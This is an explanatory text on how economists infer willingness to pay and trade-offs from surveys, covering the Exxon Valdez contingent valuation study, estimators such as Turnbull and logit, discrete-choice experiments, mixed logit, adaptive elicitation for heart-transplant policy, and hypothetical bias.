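Every way of handling protest votes makes an assumption about how much protesters value the coast. Counting the votes as ordinary no votes treats people who care about the coast as if they did not, while dropping them assumes that protesters value it as much as everyone else does. The Alaska team kept the votes as given, then statistically removed the effect of protest, which raised the estimate of median WTP from $30 to $37.

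They also adjusted for people who had not accepted the scenario. Adjusting for those who doubted that the ships would work raised the median to $42, while adjusting for those who pictured more or less damage than the interviewer had described lowered it to $27. With all three adjustments, the median was $48. The headline figure of $30 was therefore conservative, but the estimate depends heavily on what respondents have in mind when they vote.

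Respondents also guessed who had paid for the survey. The most common guess was Exxon or the oil companies, at 42 per cent, while 23 per cent guessed the government. This suggests that the wording did not obviously favour the environmental side.

### Turning votes into a value

A textbook exercise that Whitehead and colleagues reuse shows how estimation works when the data are well behaved. A project would buy marginal farmland and let it return to wetland for migrating birds. Researchers offer it at ten costs from $5 to $50, and the share of people voting yes falls from 91 per cent to 2 per cent. Whitehead and colleagues created 100 answers at each cost to match these shares and fitted a logit model, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of a yes vote to the cost A:

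Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14A)))

The intercept, 2.80, determines how likely people are to vote yes when the project is free. The cost coefficient, −0.14, determines how quickly support falls as the cost rises. The curve predicts 89 per cent yes votes at $5 and 1 per cent at $50.

To get a value from the curve, researchers find the cost at which a person is equally likely to vote yes or no. Rearranging the equation in terms of the odds of a yes vote, with p for the probability, gives:

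ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.80 − 0.14A

When p is one half, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. So 2.80 − 0.14A = 0, and A = 2.80/0.14 = $20. This is the median WTP, and also the mean, because the curve is symmetric around its midpoint.

The Turnbull estimator requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. If 80 per cent of people would pay $10 and 67 per cent would pay $15, then 13 per cent have a value between $10 and $15. The researcher counts all of them at $10, the lowest value they could have. The table applies this rule to the yes votes that the logit curve predicts.

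| Cost | Would vote yes | Value lies between this cost and the next | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 89% | 9% | $0.45 |
| $10 | 80% | 13% | $1.30 |
| $15 | 67% | 17% | $2.55 |
| $20 | 50% | 17% | $3.40 |
| $25 | 33% | 13% | $3.25 |
| $30 | 20% | 9% | $2.70 |
| $35 | 11% | 5% | $1.75 |
| $40 | 6% | 3% | $1.20 |
| $45 | 3% | 2% | $0.90 |
| $50 | 1% | 1% ($50 or more) | $0.50 |

The total is $18, the same figure Whitehead and colleagues get from the textbook votes. It is a lower bound on the mean, because each person's value is taken to be the bottom of their range, and those who refuse even $5 count as zero. Using a value near the middle of each range instead would add about $2.50. The choice of estimation method makes little difference for the textbook data, where six methods give values between $18 and $21.

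### What the Alaska votes were worth

In Alaska's survey, 67 per cent voted yes at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Unsure respondents counted as voting no. The Turnbull rule gives a mean of about $53 for these votes, of which $41 comes from the 34 per cent who voted yes at $120.

The team's published estimates combine these votes with the follow-up votes at a second cost. The median is about $30, even though half the respondents who were asked about $60 first accepted it. The follow-up votes account for much of the difference, because only 26 per cent of the people who were asked about $30 first went on to accept $60 as well.

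The $2.8 billion in the 1992 report is the median multiplied by the number of English-speaking households, about 91 million. Calculating what the public as a whole would pay requires the mean instead. The median is the cost at which a referendum would be tied, and it would not change if people who care intensely cared twice as much. Carson and colleagues later published totals based on means. The Turnbull lower bound of $53.60 per household gives $4.87 billion, and a fitted curve with a mean of $79 gives $7.19 billion.

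No court ruled on any of these figures. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution. It also spent more than $2 billion responding to the spill and restoring the area. The Coast Guard later introduced an escort programme much like the one in the survey.

The choice between median and mean can greatly change an exchange rate. Suppose a second programme had a median and a mean of $10, because people largely agreed about its value. The escort ships would be worth three of these programmes using medians and about eight using means. A delegate acting for a group needs instructions on which to use, since the choice determines how much weight a minority with strong feelings gets.

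### What real data look like

Most contingent valuation studies are smaller than the Alaska study, and their data are messier than textbook examples. Whitehead and colleagues reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 articles. The average sample was 433 people, with about 70 people at each cost and only seven in one case.

In 22 per cent of the comparisons between costs, more people voted yes at the higher cost. Some reversals like this will occur by chance even if people answer rationally, because with 70 people at each cost the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Researchers who use the Turnbull estimator merge neighbouring costs until yes votes no longer rise with cost.

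Many people also voted yes at the highest cost, a pattern economists call a fat tail. After merging, the share who did so averaged 23 per cent across data sets and was 74 per cent in one of them. Someone who accepts the highest cost might refuse to pay one more dollar or might pay ten times as much, and we can't tell which from the votes. The Turnbull estimator treats all these people as willing to pay the highest cost offered and no more, so offering higher costs may raise the estimate.

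The other end of the curve also causes problems, because the logit formula gives a negative value if fewer than half of people would vote yes at no cost. With an intercept of −0.4 and a cost coefficient of −0.01, for example, WTP is −$40, which implies that the typical household would have to be paid $40 to accept a cleaner river. One common correction removes the part of the curve where the cost is below zero, and the same votes then give a value of $51. In the 120 data sets, 18 per cent of the uncorrected logit values were negative.

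Across all the data sets, the average corrected logit estimate was more than four times the average uncorrected one. These averages combine different currencies without converting them, so the ratio depends heavily on studies in currencies where prices are large numbers. When Whitehead and colleagues left out the data sets with negative values, the averages from the six methods ranged from 332 to 617, so the highest was still nearly twice the lowest.

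The estimation method can also determine whether a survey appears to pass a test. The data sets allowed 52 comparisons in which theory predicts which group should have the higher value, for instance because it would avoid a larger health risk. At the 90 per cent confidence level, the Turnbull estimates differed significantly in 60 per cent of these comparisons and the corrected logit estimates in 37 per cent. The Turnbull estimator merges cost levels, which smooths out irregularities in the votes and makes the estimates look more precise, so its higher rate does not necessarily mean it is better at finding real differences.

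Larger samples reduce these problems. Whitehead and colleagues also see promise in asking each person to vote several times on programmes that differ in cost and other features, which makes the survey much like a discrete-choice experiment.

### The industry's criticism and the Arrow-Solow panel

Exxon sponsored a conference on contingent valuation, and Hausman edited the papers as a book in 1993. The critics mostly attacked respondents' answers rather than the statistics. Peter Diamond and Hausman argued that the answers resembled charitable giving, since many people offered nothing and most others offered a sizeable sum. They argued that respondents were expressing approval and enjoying the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Other critics argued that people forget how many other things they have to pay for, or reported that stated values hardly rose with the number of birds saved.

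Both sides had money at stake. Alaska paid for a survey that could support its claim for damages, and Exxon paid for research that could undermine that claim.

The NOAA panel took several of the criticisms seriously. It doubted that a household would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each of the many kinds of environmental damage that a survey might describe. It also expected surveys to overstate what people would pay. But it did not think a total of billions of dollars was absurd in itself, since even $20 from each of 100 million households makes $2 billion. It also rejected the claim that the answers contain no useful information.

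The panel's solution was a demanding set of guidelines. Researchers should interview a random sample, describe the programme accurately and ask for a vote on a stated cost. They should make clear that paying would leave less money for other things and, just before the vote, remind people of similar natural resources that remain undamaged. Afterwards, they should ask why people voted as they did. Where two designs seem equally good, they should use the one likely to give the lower value.

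The panel placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would consider the findings unreliable if many people refused to take part, if respondents did not understand the task, did not believe that nature would recover, or voted for reasons unrelated to the programme's cost or value, or if their answers did not vary enough with the amount of damage.

Carson and colleagues say that the Alaska survey already followed most of these recommendations. The panel praised the survey's reporting but criticized the researchers for not testing how the photographs affected people and for not checking well enough whether respondents believed the account of nature's recovery. The panel also asked whether people value ten years of prevention the same as a faster clean-up of a spill that has already happened. The weaker the link between these two values, the less useful the survey is in court as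 evidence of the damage.

### How the guidance has changed

The panel wrote its rules for American lawsuits over oil spills, while Johnston and colleagues (2017) wrote guidelines for public decisions of all kinds, in any country. They kept the panel's emphasis on careful description and pretesting but relaxed several of its rules. MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, still cites the 2017 guidelines in its guide to running such surveys.

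| Choice | Arrow and colleagues, 1993 | Johnston and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach people | Preferably face to face; mail unlikely to be reliable | Depends on the study; use the telephone with caution |
| What to ask for | WTP | WTP or WTA, with reasons for the choice |
| Form of the decision | Referendum | Referendum where it is realistic |
| Option not to answer | Always | Not always |
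| Non-response | A high rate makes results unreliable | Look for bias directly; do not rely on the rate alone |

New evidence prompted some of these changes. By 2017, many researchers were running surveys online, and a review of 17 studies that compared online surveys with other kinds had found only minor differences in the resulting values.

The panel wanted a "would not vote" option so that people without an opinion would not have to invent one. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues tested the idea in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1995) by adding the option to the *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire. Once they counted "would not vote" answers as votes against, neither the split between votes for and against nor the estimated WTP changed. Johnston and colleagues add that such an option can let people avoid the effort of deciding, but would still consider it for sensitive topics.

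The 1993 guidelines did not cover choice experiments. Johnston and colleagues recommend contingent valuation when people see a change as a whole or when the decision is about one fixed package, such as the damage from a particular spill. Contingent valuation is less practical when the package is still open to negotiation. A council that wanted to know how residents would trade trees against cheap flats would need a separate valuation question for each combination it might consider. Each answer would give a value for the whole combination, without showing how much of it came from the trees.

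## Inferring trade-offs with conjoint analysis and discrete-choice experiments

A hypothetical charity protects forest and vaccinates children. Its board wants to know how members would trade one goal against the other, so it runs a discrete-choice experiment and shows them pairs of plans for the coming year, such as this one.

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Forest protected | 500 hectares | 200 hectares |
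| Children vaccinated | 100 | 300 |
| Added to the member's annual fee | $20 | $15 |

The board infers trade-offs from the packages members choose, so members don't have to say what a hectare or a vaccination is worth. A member who chooses B gives up 300 hectares of forest for 200 more vaccinated children and a saving of $5, so she values those two gains together more than the forest. The board learns little from one choice, but her choices between other pairs narrow the range of possible exchange rates. If the fee is the same in both packages and she would give up 200 hectares but not 300 to vaccinate another 100 children, her exchange rate is between 200 and 300 hectares per 100 children.

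Real answers are less consistent because people misread tables, change their minds and care about things the tables don't include. Researchers therefore collect many choices and fit a statistical model that allows for some randomness.

### From choices to exchange rates

In McFadden's model, a package's worth to a person, or utility U, is a measured part V plus a random part ε:

U = V + ε

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this random-utility model in 1927 for choices between two options, and McFadden extended it to longer lists. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, explain that the random part covers whatever the researcher has not identified, including people's own inconsistency. People choose the package with the highest U, but since researchers cannot see ε, they can predict only how likely each choice is. McFadden assumed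 that the random parts are independent and follow a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution. The probability of choosing B over A then has a simple form, the logit:

Pr(B) = exp(V_B) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

For the invented charity, suppose that 100 hectares of forest add 0.04 to a member's utility, 100 vaccinated children add 0.10, and each dollar on the fee takes away 0.02. The two packages then come to:

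V_A = (0.04 × 5) + (0.10 × 1) − (0.02 × 20) = −0.10

V_B = (0.04 × 2) + (0.10 × 3) − (0.02 × 15) = 0.08

B leads by 0.18, so the member chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.18)), or about 0.54. In a real survey, researchers would start with people's choices and use a computer to search for the coefficients that make those choices as probable as possible.

The exchange rates are ratios of these coefficients. Dividing 0.04 by 0.02 gives $2 per 100 hectares, and dividing 0.10 by 0.02 gives $5 per 100 children. The rate between forest and vaccination can be calculated without the dollar coefficient. If vaccinating 100 more children adds 0.10, the charity can give up 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 lots of 100 hectares and leave the member equally well off, so vaccinating 100 children is worth 250 hectares of forest to the member. Hess (2026) points out in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*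 that any attribute can serve as the unit for expressing the others.

The size of a coefficient can't be interpreted on its own, because it also depends on how random the choices are. If the members answered carelessly and the random part were twice as large, the coefficients would halve to 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01. The chance of choosing B would fall to 0.52, but 100 children would still be worth 250 hectares. Someone who compared these members with a more careful group might conclude that they cared half as much about forest, when they had only answered less carefully. Louviere and colleagues warn against comparing coefficients across groups for this reason.

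Ratios are also unreliable when the denominator may be close to zero. If the cost coefficient were −0.002 instead of −0.02, vaccinating 100 children would be worth $50 instead of $5. Carson (2019) showed that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because the survey always leaves some chance that the true cost coefficient is almost zero. Hess defends the usual formula as the correct standard error in large samples. The dispute should matter mainly when a survey measures the cost coefficient imprecisely. The rate between forest and vaccination has the same problem if members hardly care about the forest.

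The linear form of V also relies on strong assumptions. Every extra 100 hectares is worth the same, whether the charity already protects 500 hectares or 50,000. The value of forest does not depend on how many children the charity vaccinates, and the twentieth dollar of cost lowers V by as much as the first. Under these assumptions, doubling the hectares always doubles their value, which means the scope elasticity is exactly one.

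Researchers can use curves instead, or add terms for combinations of attributes, but the exchange rate then changes with the quantities. In a transport example from Hess, the effect of cost is logarithmic, and saving one minute on a journey that costs 10 is worth 0.2. The traveller could pay up to about 8.2 to save half an hour without being worse off, whereas multiplying the one-minute value by 30 gives only 6. A delegate that applied the charity's rate of 250 hectares to a deal over 50,000 hectares could make a much larger error.

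### Rating packages and choosing between them

In traditional conjoint analysis, people rate or rank packages. A member might give package A six points out of ten and package B seven. Researchers then estimate how many points each attribute adds and divide one estimate by another, much as they do with choices.

Louviere and colleagues object that no theory of behaviour connects the points to what people would choose. The mathematics behind conjoint analysis gives the conditions under which rankings can be represented by adding up separate scores for each feature, and people's rankings usually break at least one of them. The theory also doesn't account for random error. Conjoint researchers can still calculate a ratio of coefficients, but according to Louviere and colleagues, nothing in their model justifies treating it as willingness to pay (WTP).

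Conjoint tasks can also consist entirely of options that people could never take. A researcher could ask someone to rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls-Royce even if they couldn't afford any of them. In a choice experiment, at least one option has to be feasible, and this is often the option to buy nothing.

Researchers can also test the random-utility model against behaviour. If people have the same preferences in a survey as in a market, the two sets of coefficients should be proportional, even if choices are noisier in one setting. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa found no significant departure from proportionality in two sets of data on travel between Dutch cities. Louviere and colleagues report that the coefficients were often close to proportional in dozens of later tests, though Louviere helped to develop choice experiments and so is not a neutral judge. Researchers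 cannot run this test for passive-use values.

Writers disagree on the labels, so the one a study uses is a poor guide to its method. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, use "choice-based conjoint analysis" for surveys in which people choose from hypothetical menus. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) reports an online "conjoint experiment" on incentives for charitable giving, but its analysis uses a random-utility model and divides each coefficient by the cost coefficient. Louviere and colleagues would count both as choice experiments.

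### Designing the choices

Researchers first choose the attributes, usually by drawing up a long list from earlier studies, interviews and experts, then merging or dropping items. Of the 18 studies in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a review of choice experiments, 17 drew on published literature and 11 on interviews or focus groups. According to *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020), about 70 per cent of choice experiments use three to seven attributes. The guide also tells designers to include a price, but they need one only if they want to express values in money.

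Leaving out an important attribute can distort the estimated weights of the others. If the charity's packages do not mention where the forest is, some members may assume that a larger area is further away, so their choices would reflect distance as well as size.

The levels are the values each attribute can take, such as 200 or 500 hectares. With only two levels, researchers have to assume a straight line between them, so testing for a curve takes at least three. The levels should also cover the range of deals a delegate might face, since the exchange rate outside the tested levels is a guess.

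Even small designs produce more combinations than anyone could compare. With four levels each for forest, children and cost, the charity would have 64 packages and 2,016 possible pairs. *Musculoskeletal patients' preferences for care from physiotherapists or support workers* had 1,536 possible combinations and used software to select 16 choice tasks, split into two sets of eight. The software searches for tasks that allow the most precise estimates. If the larger forest always came with the higher fee, for instance, researchers couldn't separate their effects.

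Many of the designs that ask the fewest questions include just enough packages to estimate each attribute's separate effect, so the researcher must assume that the effects simply add up. If some members value forest more when the charity also vaccinates the children who live near it, the researcher will wrongly attribute part of that extra value to forest or vaccination alone. Louviere and colleagues note that WTP estimates can then be far off, and that the researcher cannot detect the error from the data. Johnston and colleagues therefore recommend designs that generally allow for such interactions.

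To choose efficient tasks, the software also needs rough values for the coefficients the survey is meant to estimate, which pilot surveys can provide. But the tasks that are most efficient in theory tend to be difficult, and Johnston and colleagues cite two studies in which people's choices became less consistent as efficiency and complexity rose.

If one package in a choice task protects more forest, vaccinates more children and costs less than the others, everyone should choose it, so the answers contain no information about trade-offs. Cherchi and Hensher (2015), in *Stated preference surveys and experimental design*, cite evidence that such tasks can seriously bias the coefficients. They recommend removing them, along with implausible combinations, even if this makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

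Researchers disagree about how many tasks people can manage. Cherchi and Hensher report good experiences with at least 15 attributes and sometimes more than 40 tasks, but also describe studies in which answers became noisier as people tired. In 2012, Hess and co-workers tested for fatigue in several data sets and found no clear decline. Most surveys are moderate in length. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* covers 50 studies with a median of five attributes. In the 44 studies that gave each person a fixed number of tasks, the median was 12.

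Splitting the tasks between groups shortens the survey but makes individuals harder to compare. Two people in different groups may appear to have different values only because they answered different questions. As a remedy, Cherchi and Hensher describe giving all respondents some questions in common.

The last decision is whether to let people choose neither package. The physiotherapy researchers left this option out because real patients would have to see one of the two kinds of staff. Where people can refuse in real life, a forced choice hides whether they would accept any of the options. This was a problem in about half of the studies reviewed in *Stated preferences of adolescents and young adults for sexual and reproductive health*.

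A delegate needs to know when the charity's members would prefer no new plan, as well as their exchange rates. At those rates, package A provides $10 worth of forest and $5 worth of vaccination for $20, so it leaves members $5 worse off than doing nothing. Package B provides $19 worth of benefits for $15, so it leaves them $4 better off. If "neither" has a utility of zero, the logit formula predicts that about 36 per cent would choose B, 33 per cent neither and 30 per cent A.

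### Estimating one person's exchange rates

So far, every member of the charity has had the same coefficients. If members' values differ, a delegate acting for one member needs that member's own coefficients. CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide for users of the R statistics software, explains that fitting a separate model to each person takes far more choices than most surveys collect.

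Mixed logit gets round this by using everyone's choices to learn about each person. Researchers assume that coefficients vary across the population, perhaps along a bell curve, and estimate the average and the spread. They then use Bayes' rule to work out where a particular person probably lies:

h(β | y) = P(y | β) g(β) / P(y)

Here β is a person's coefficients and y is the choices they made. g(β) is how common those coefficients are in the population, P(y | β) is how likely someone with those coefficients is to make those choices, and P(y) is the average of that likelihood across the population.

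Suppose half the charity's members have a forest coefficient of 0.07 and the other half 0.01, with everything else as before. The first group would choose package A 48 per cent of the time and the second 43 per cent. If a member chooses A, the probability that she belongs to the first group rises from 50 to only 52 per cent. If she chose the forest package in ten such pairs in a row, that probability would reach 73 per cent.

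Estimates of a person's coefficients improve as that person makes more choices, at a rate that depends on how noisy the choices are. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, simulated customers whose coefficients they knew and which had a standard deviation of one. Guessing the population average for everybody gave an average error of 0.8. Using one choice per person reduced the error to 0.72, ten choices to about 0.45, 20 to 0.35 and 50 to 0.25. Most of the reduction came from the first ten choices, but the error was still noticeable after 50.

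They also studied 361 real households that had chosen among four electricity suppliers in each of 8 to 12 tasks. The researchers set aside each household's last choice and tried to predict it. Using only the population's preferences, they assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the option the household chose. Using the household's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The predictions improved for 260 households and got worse for the other 101.

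Hierarchical Bayes rests on the same idea. It differs mainly in treating the population's average and spread as uncertain too, and estimating them together with each person's coefficients by drawing many possible values. With either method, a person who has answered only a few questions gets an estimate close to the population average. A delegate relying on that estimate would treat a member with unusual values as more typical than she is.

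Averaging people's exchange rates also requires care, because two correct calculations can give different results depending on which value is used as the unit. In the divided charity, 100 children are worth 143 hectares to one half and 1,000 to the other, which averages 571. If the board uses children as the unit instead, 100 hectares are worth 70 children to the first half and 10 to the second, which averages 40. That is equivalent to 250 hectares per 100 children.

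Researchers also have to decide how their model lets sensitivity to cost vary between people. Revelt and Train gave everyone the same cost coefficient, partly because values near zero would imply absurdly large WTP. Hess considers a shared coefficient unrealistic, since people usually differ a lot in how much they mind paying. A common alternative lets all the coefficients vary but assumes that they are unrelated, which implies that people who mind costs more have lower WTP for everything. Hess shows that estimating how the coefficients vary together avoids imposing this pattern, at least when each one has a known sign and a suitable distribution.

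### Adaptive questions and the heart-transplant study

A survey can measure one person's trade-offs faster if it chooses each question based on the previous answers. Suppose a member's rate could be anywhere from 0 to 800 hectares per 100 children. Software first asks whether she would give up 400 hectares, and she says no. She then says yes to 200 and no to 300. After three questions, her rate must be between 200 and 300.

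With several attributes, each answer instead rules out part of a many-sided region of possible weights. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, point out that this approach assumes people make no mistakes. If the member had wrongly agreed to give up 400 hectares, the software would have discarded her true rate, and no later answer could have recovered it. Bayesian versions treat the weights that conflict with an answer as less likely, not impossible.

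Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used adaptive questions to measure trade-offs that did not involve money. They asked people to compare the results that two whole systems would produce, then used a computer to find rules for allocating hearts that would achieve the preferred results. Earlier researchers had often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses the system's goals with the means of reaching them.

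Each question compared two options on six outcomes. In one example, option B gave 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it also meant 95 fewer transplants a year, including 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either option or answer that it was too close to call.

The software assumed a linear utility function. The researchers proved that without some such restriction, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The software used each of up to 30 questions to cut the region of possible weights through its centre. If that did not settle the weights precisely enough, it compared samples from a long list of candidates and discarded those that the answers ruled out. In simulations with noisy answers, this method had 30 per cent less error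 than a leading alternative.

The 26 respondents came from academic communities. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The researchers dropped people who did not finish, who had left after about eight questions on average. The remaining respondents gave these average weights:

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
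| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels (shorter is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers first put each outcome on a scale from zero to one, so the weights are not yet exchange rates in everyday units. Moving years of life from the bottom of their scale to the top is worth about 1.3 times as much as doing the same for survival. To work out how many years of life are worth one percentage point of survival, readers also need the end points of both scales. The weights are averages, and people disagreed widely, especially about patients who are hard to match.

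To test the weights, the researchers asked each person ten new, randomly chosen questions. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers exactly, well above chance, or 80 per cent when answers that were too close to call were excluded. Agreement rose to 91.2 per cent when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in utility. Even so, a delegate using these weights to decide each question separately would have contradicted the person's own answer about one time in four.

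The researchers then tested whether language models could do better by reading people's explanations of their choices, which half of the respondents had written. For these 13 people, the straight-line model correctly predicted 82.3 per cent of the 130 fresh answers. Three language models, given the earlier answers and the explanations, predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent. Adding the estimated weights raised the best result to 79.2 per cent, only four fewer correct answers than the straight-line model. The test shows no gain from the language models, but it is too small to show that they are worse, and at least two of the three were small models.

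Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design a new allocation policy and tested it on data from 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. But a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement required knowing only that years of life mattered most. The precise weights made more difference to fairness, since the new policy gave transplants to 66.2 per cent of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 60.8 per cent under the simple rule.

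### Ignored attributes and simplifying rules

The random-utility model assumes that people weigh every attribute, but many do not. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on public-transport fares, 11.3 per cent of respondents picked the same option in all eight tasks, which may mean they ignored some attributes. The researchers checked whether these respondents had affected the main estimates and found the estimates virtually unchanged.

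Which exchange rates are distorted depends on which attribute people ignore. If a quarter of the charity's members ignored the fee, the average cost coefficient would shrink from −0.02 to roughly −0.015. The estimated value of vaccinating 100 children would rise from $5 to about $6.70, but it would still equal the value of 250 hectares of forest. If a quarter ignored the forest instead, its coefficient would fall to roughly 0.03, and vaccinating 100 children would appear to be worth about 333 hectares.

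Whether this is an error depends on why people ignored the attribute. Cherchi and Hensher list several reasons, including boredom, a belief that the attribute is irrelevant, and real indifference. A member who does not care about forest should have a forest coefficient of zero, but one who was too tired to read that row of the table may care a lot about it.

Researchers can ask about this directly. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, respondents completed 12 tasks, then ranked the attributes by importance and explained their top choice. Alternatively, a statistical model can include a group of people whose coefficient for an attribute is zero. Such people are hard to distinguish from those who care only a little about the attribute, and *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) attributes many of the high rates of ignored attributes in earlier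 studies to models that were too restrictive. Using a more flexible model, it finds that about 23 per cent of travellers were insensitive to waiting time and that no other attribute was ignored.

Some people follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the package that vaccinates the most children. For them, no amount of forest would make up for one unvaccinated child, so they have no exchange rate between the two, but the software will calculate one anyway. The rule is also easy to confuse with a strong preference. If the survey never offers more than 500 extra hectares in exchange for vaccinating 100 fewer children, a member who would need at least 600 will also choose the children every time. A delegate should accept 700 hectares on that member's behalf, but not on behalf of someone who follows the rule. Adding a few tasks with much larger amounts of forest would help to tell them apart.

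Surveys can also include tasks that check how people are answering. *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* included a practice task, a repeated task to check whether patients gave the same answer twice, and a task to test whether they were weighing the attributes against each other. Johnston and colleagues recommend using only a few attributes, chosen because they matter to both respondents and decision-makers.

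### When to value the whole and when to value the parts

With one choice experiment, the charity's board could evaluate any mixture of forest, vaccination and fees within the levels tested, without the separate questions that contingent valuation would need. That works only if people value the parts separately, and Johnston and colleagues warn that a list of features may miss part of what people value in a landscape. A short table can also oversimplify a complicated change, but a long description can make it hard to see what differs. Studies comparing choice experiments with contingent valuation have had mixed results, and the surveys differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why.

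A board unsure which method to use could use both, estimating exchange rates with a choice experiment and then asking a separate group to vote on one complete plan. If the estimated values of the plan's parts add up to much more or less than the value of the whole plan, the straight-line form is a likely cause. Incentives could also explain the gap, because people who face a series of choices may have less reason to answer each one truthfully than people who vote once.

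## Getting answers that match what people would do

A charity member who picks the package with the $20 fee does not have to pay $20. She may answer in good faith and still hesitate when she has to pay. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real.

Researchers usually measure the gap between stated and actual payments by offering the same good to two groups. People in one group say what they would pay, while people in the other pay with real money. If the stated average is $20 and the actual average is $10, the ratio is 2. Peter Bohm published an early comparison of this kind in 1972, and results since then have varied widely. Stated and actual values agreed in a 1987 study of strawberries, but in a 1994 experiment one group said they would pay $109 on average and the other paid $12.

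### How large the bias is

In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three, with more bias in questions about compensation than about payment. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) showed in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that this second result depended on two extreme observations from the 1987 tree-planting experiment, which had measured stated and real values by different methods. They kept only studies of willingness to pay (WTP) that used the same method for both. The average ratio of stated to real values was still 2.60, but half the ratios were 1.35 or lower.

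Later reviews are broader. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covers 131 studies. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 87, split almost evenly between public and private goods. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) is limited to surveys that asked for values directly, and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) is limited to private goods and services.

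| Review | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median or pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Penn and Hu | 908 | Almost 2 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | – | 1.21 (pooled) |

A pooled ratio gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. The means are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very high ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08. The reviews also share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

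Kanya and colleagues wrote mainly for health economists, but only 23 per cent of their comparisons concern health, and most of those involve preventive products such as treated mosquito nets. They also found that surveys with hypothetical payments often differed in design from those with real payments, which may explain some of the gap between the results.

The "real" payments are also an imperfect benchmark, because most come from experiments in which people know that someone is watching. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues counted 39 tests of choice experiments that used a somewhat more realistic experiment as the benchmark, and only seven that used people's everyday behaviour when unobserved. Hypothetical bias doesn't always inflate values. Most transport studies find that people value saving travel time less in surveys than on the road.

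Reviewers agree less about the causes. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, Schmidt and Bijmolt found less, and Penn and Hu found no clear difference. Reviewers also seem to disagree about conjoint analysis and choice experiments. Marketing textbooks often recommend these indirect methods because they resemble shopping, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the methods overstated real values by about ten percentage points more than direct questions did. The predicted overstatement for everyday goods was 19 per cent with indirect methods and 9 per cent with direct ones. For speciality goods, which people search hard for, it was 40 and 28 per cent respectively.

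Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, found less bias in methods based on choices. The findings conflict partly because the researchers classified methods differently. Murphy and colleagues grouped conjoint tasks with yes-or-no votes and compared both with auctions and open-ended questions, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt counted a yes-or-no question about a price as a direct method. But Penn and Hu found that choice experiments themselves reduced bias, so the matter isn't settled.

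### What the bias does to an exchange rate

Overstatement changes the exchange rate between two goods only if people overstate one by a larger factor than the other. Murphy and colleagues' results suggest that people inflate larger values more. Their model predicts almost no bias for a stated value of $10, but predicts that a stated value of $32.50 is twice the real value. Suppose the charity's members say they would pay $10 for a forest project and $32.50 for a vaccination project. Their stated values make the vaccination project worth 3.25 forest projects, but at the predicted real values of $10 and $16.25, it is worth only about 1.6.

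This correction is too crude to apply to a single survey. The model compares different studies, and a study with unusually inflated answers will tend to have both a high stated value and a high ratio, which produces some of the pattern automatically.

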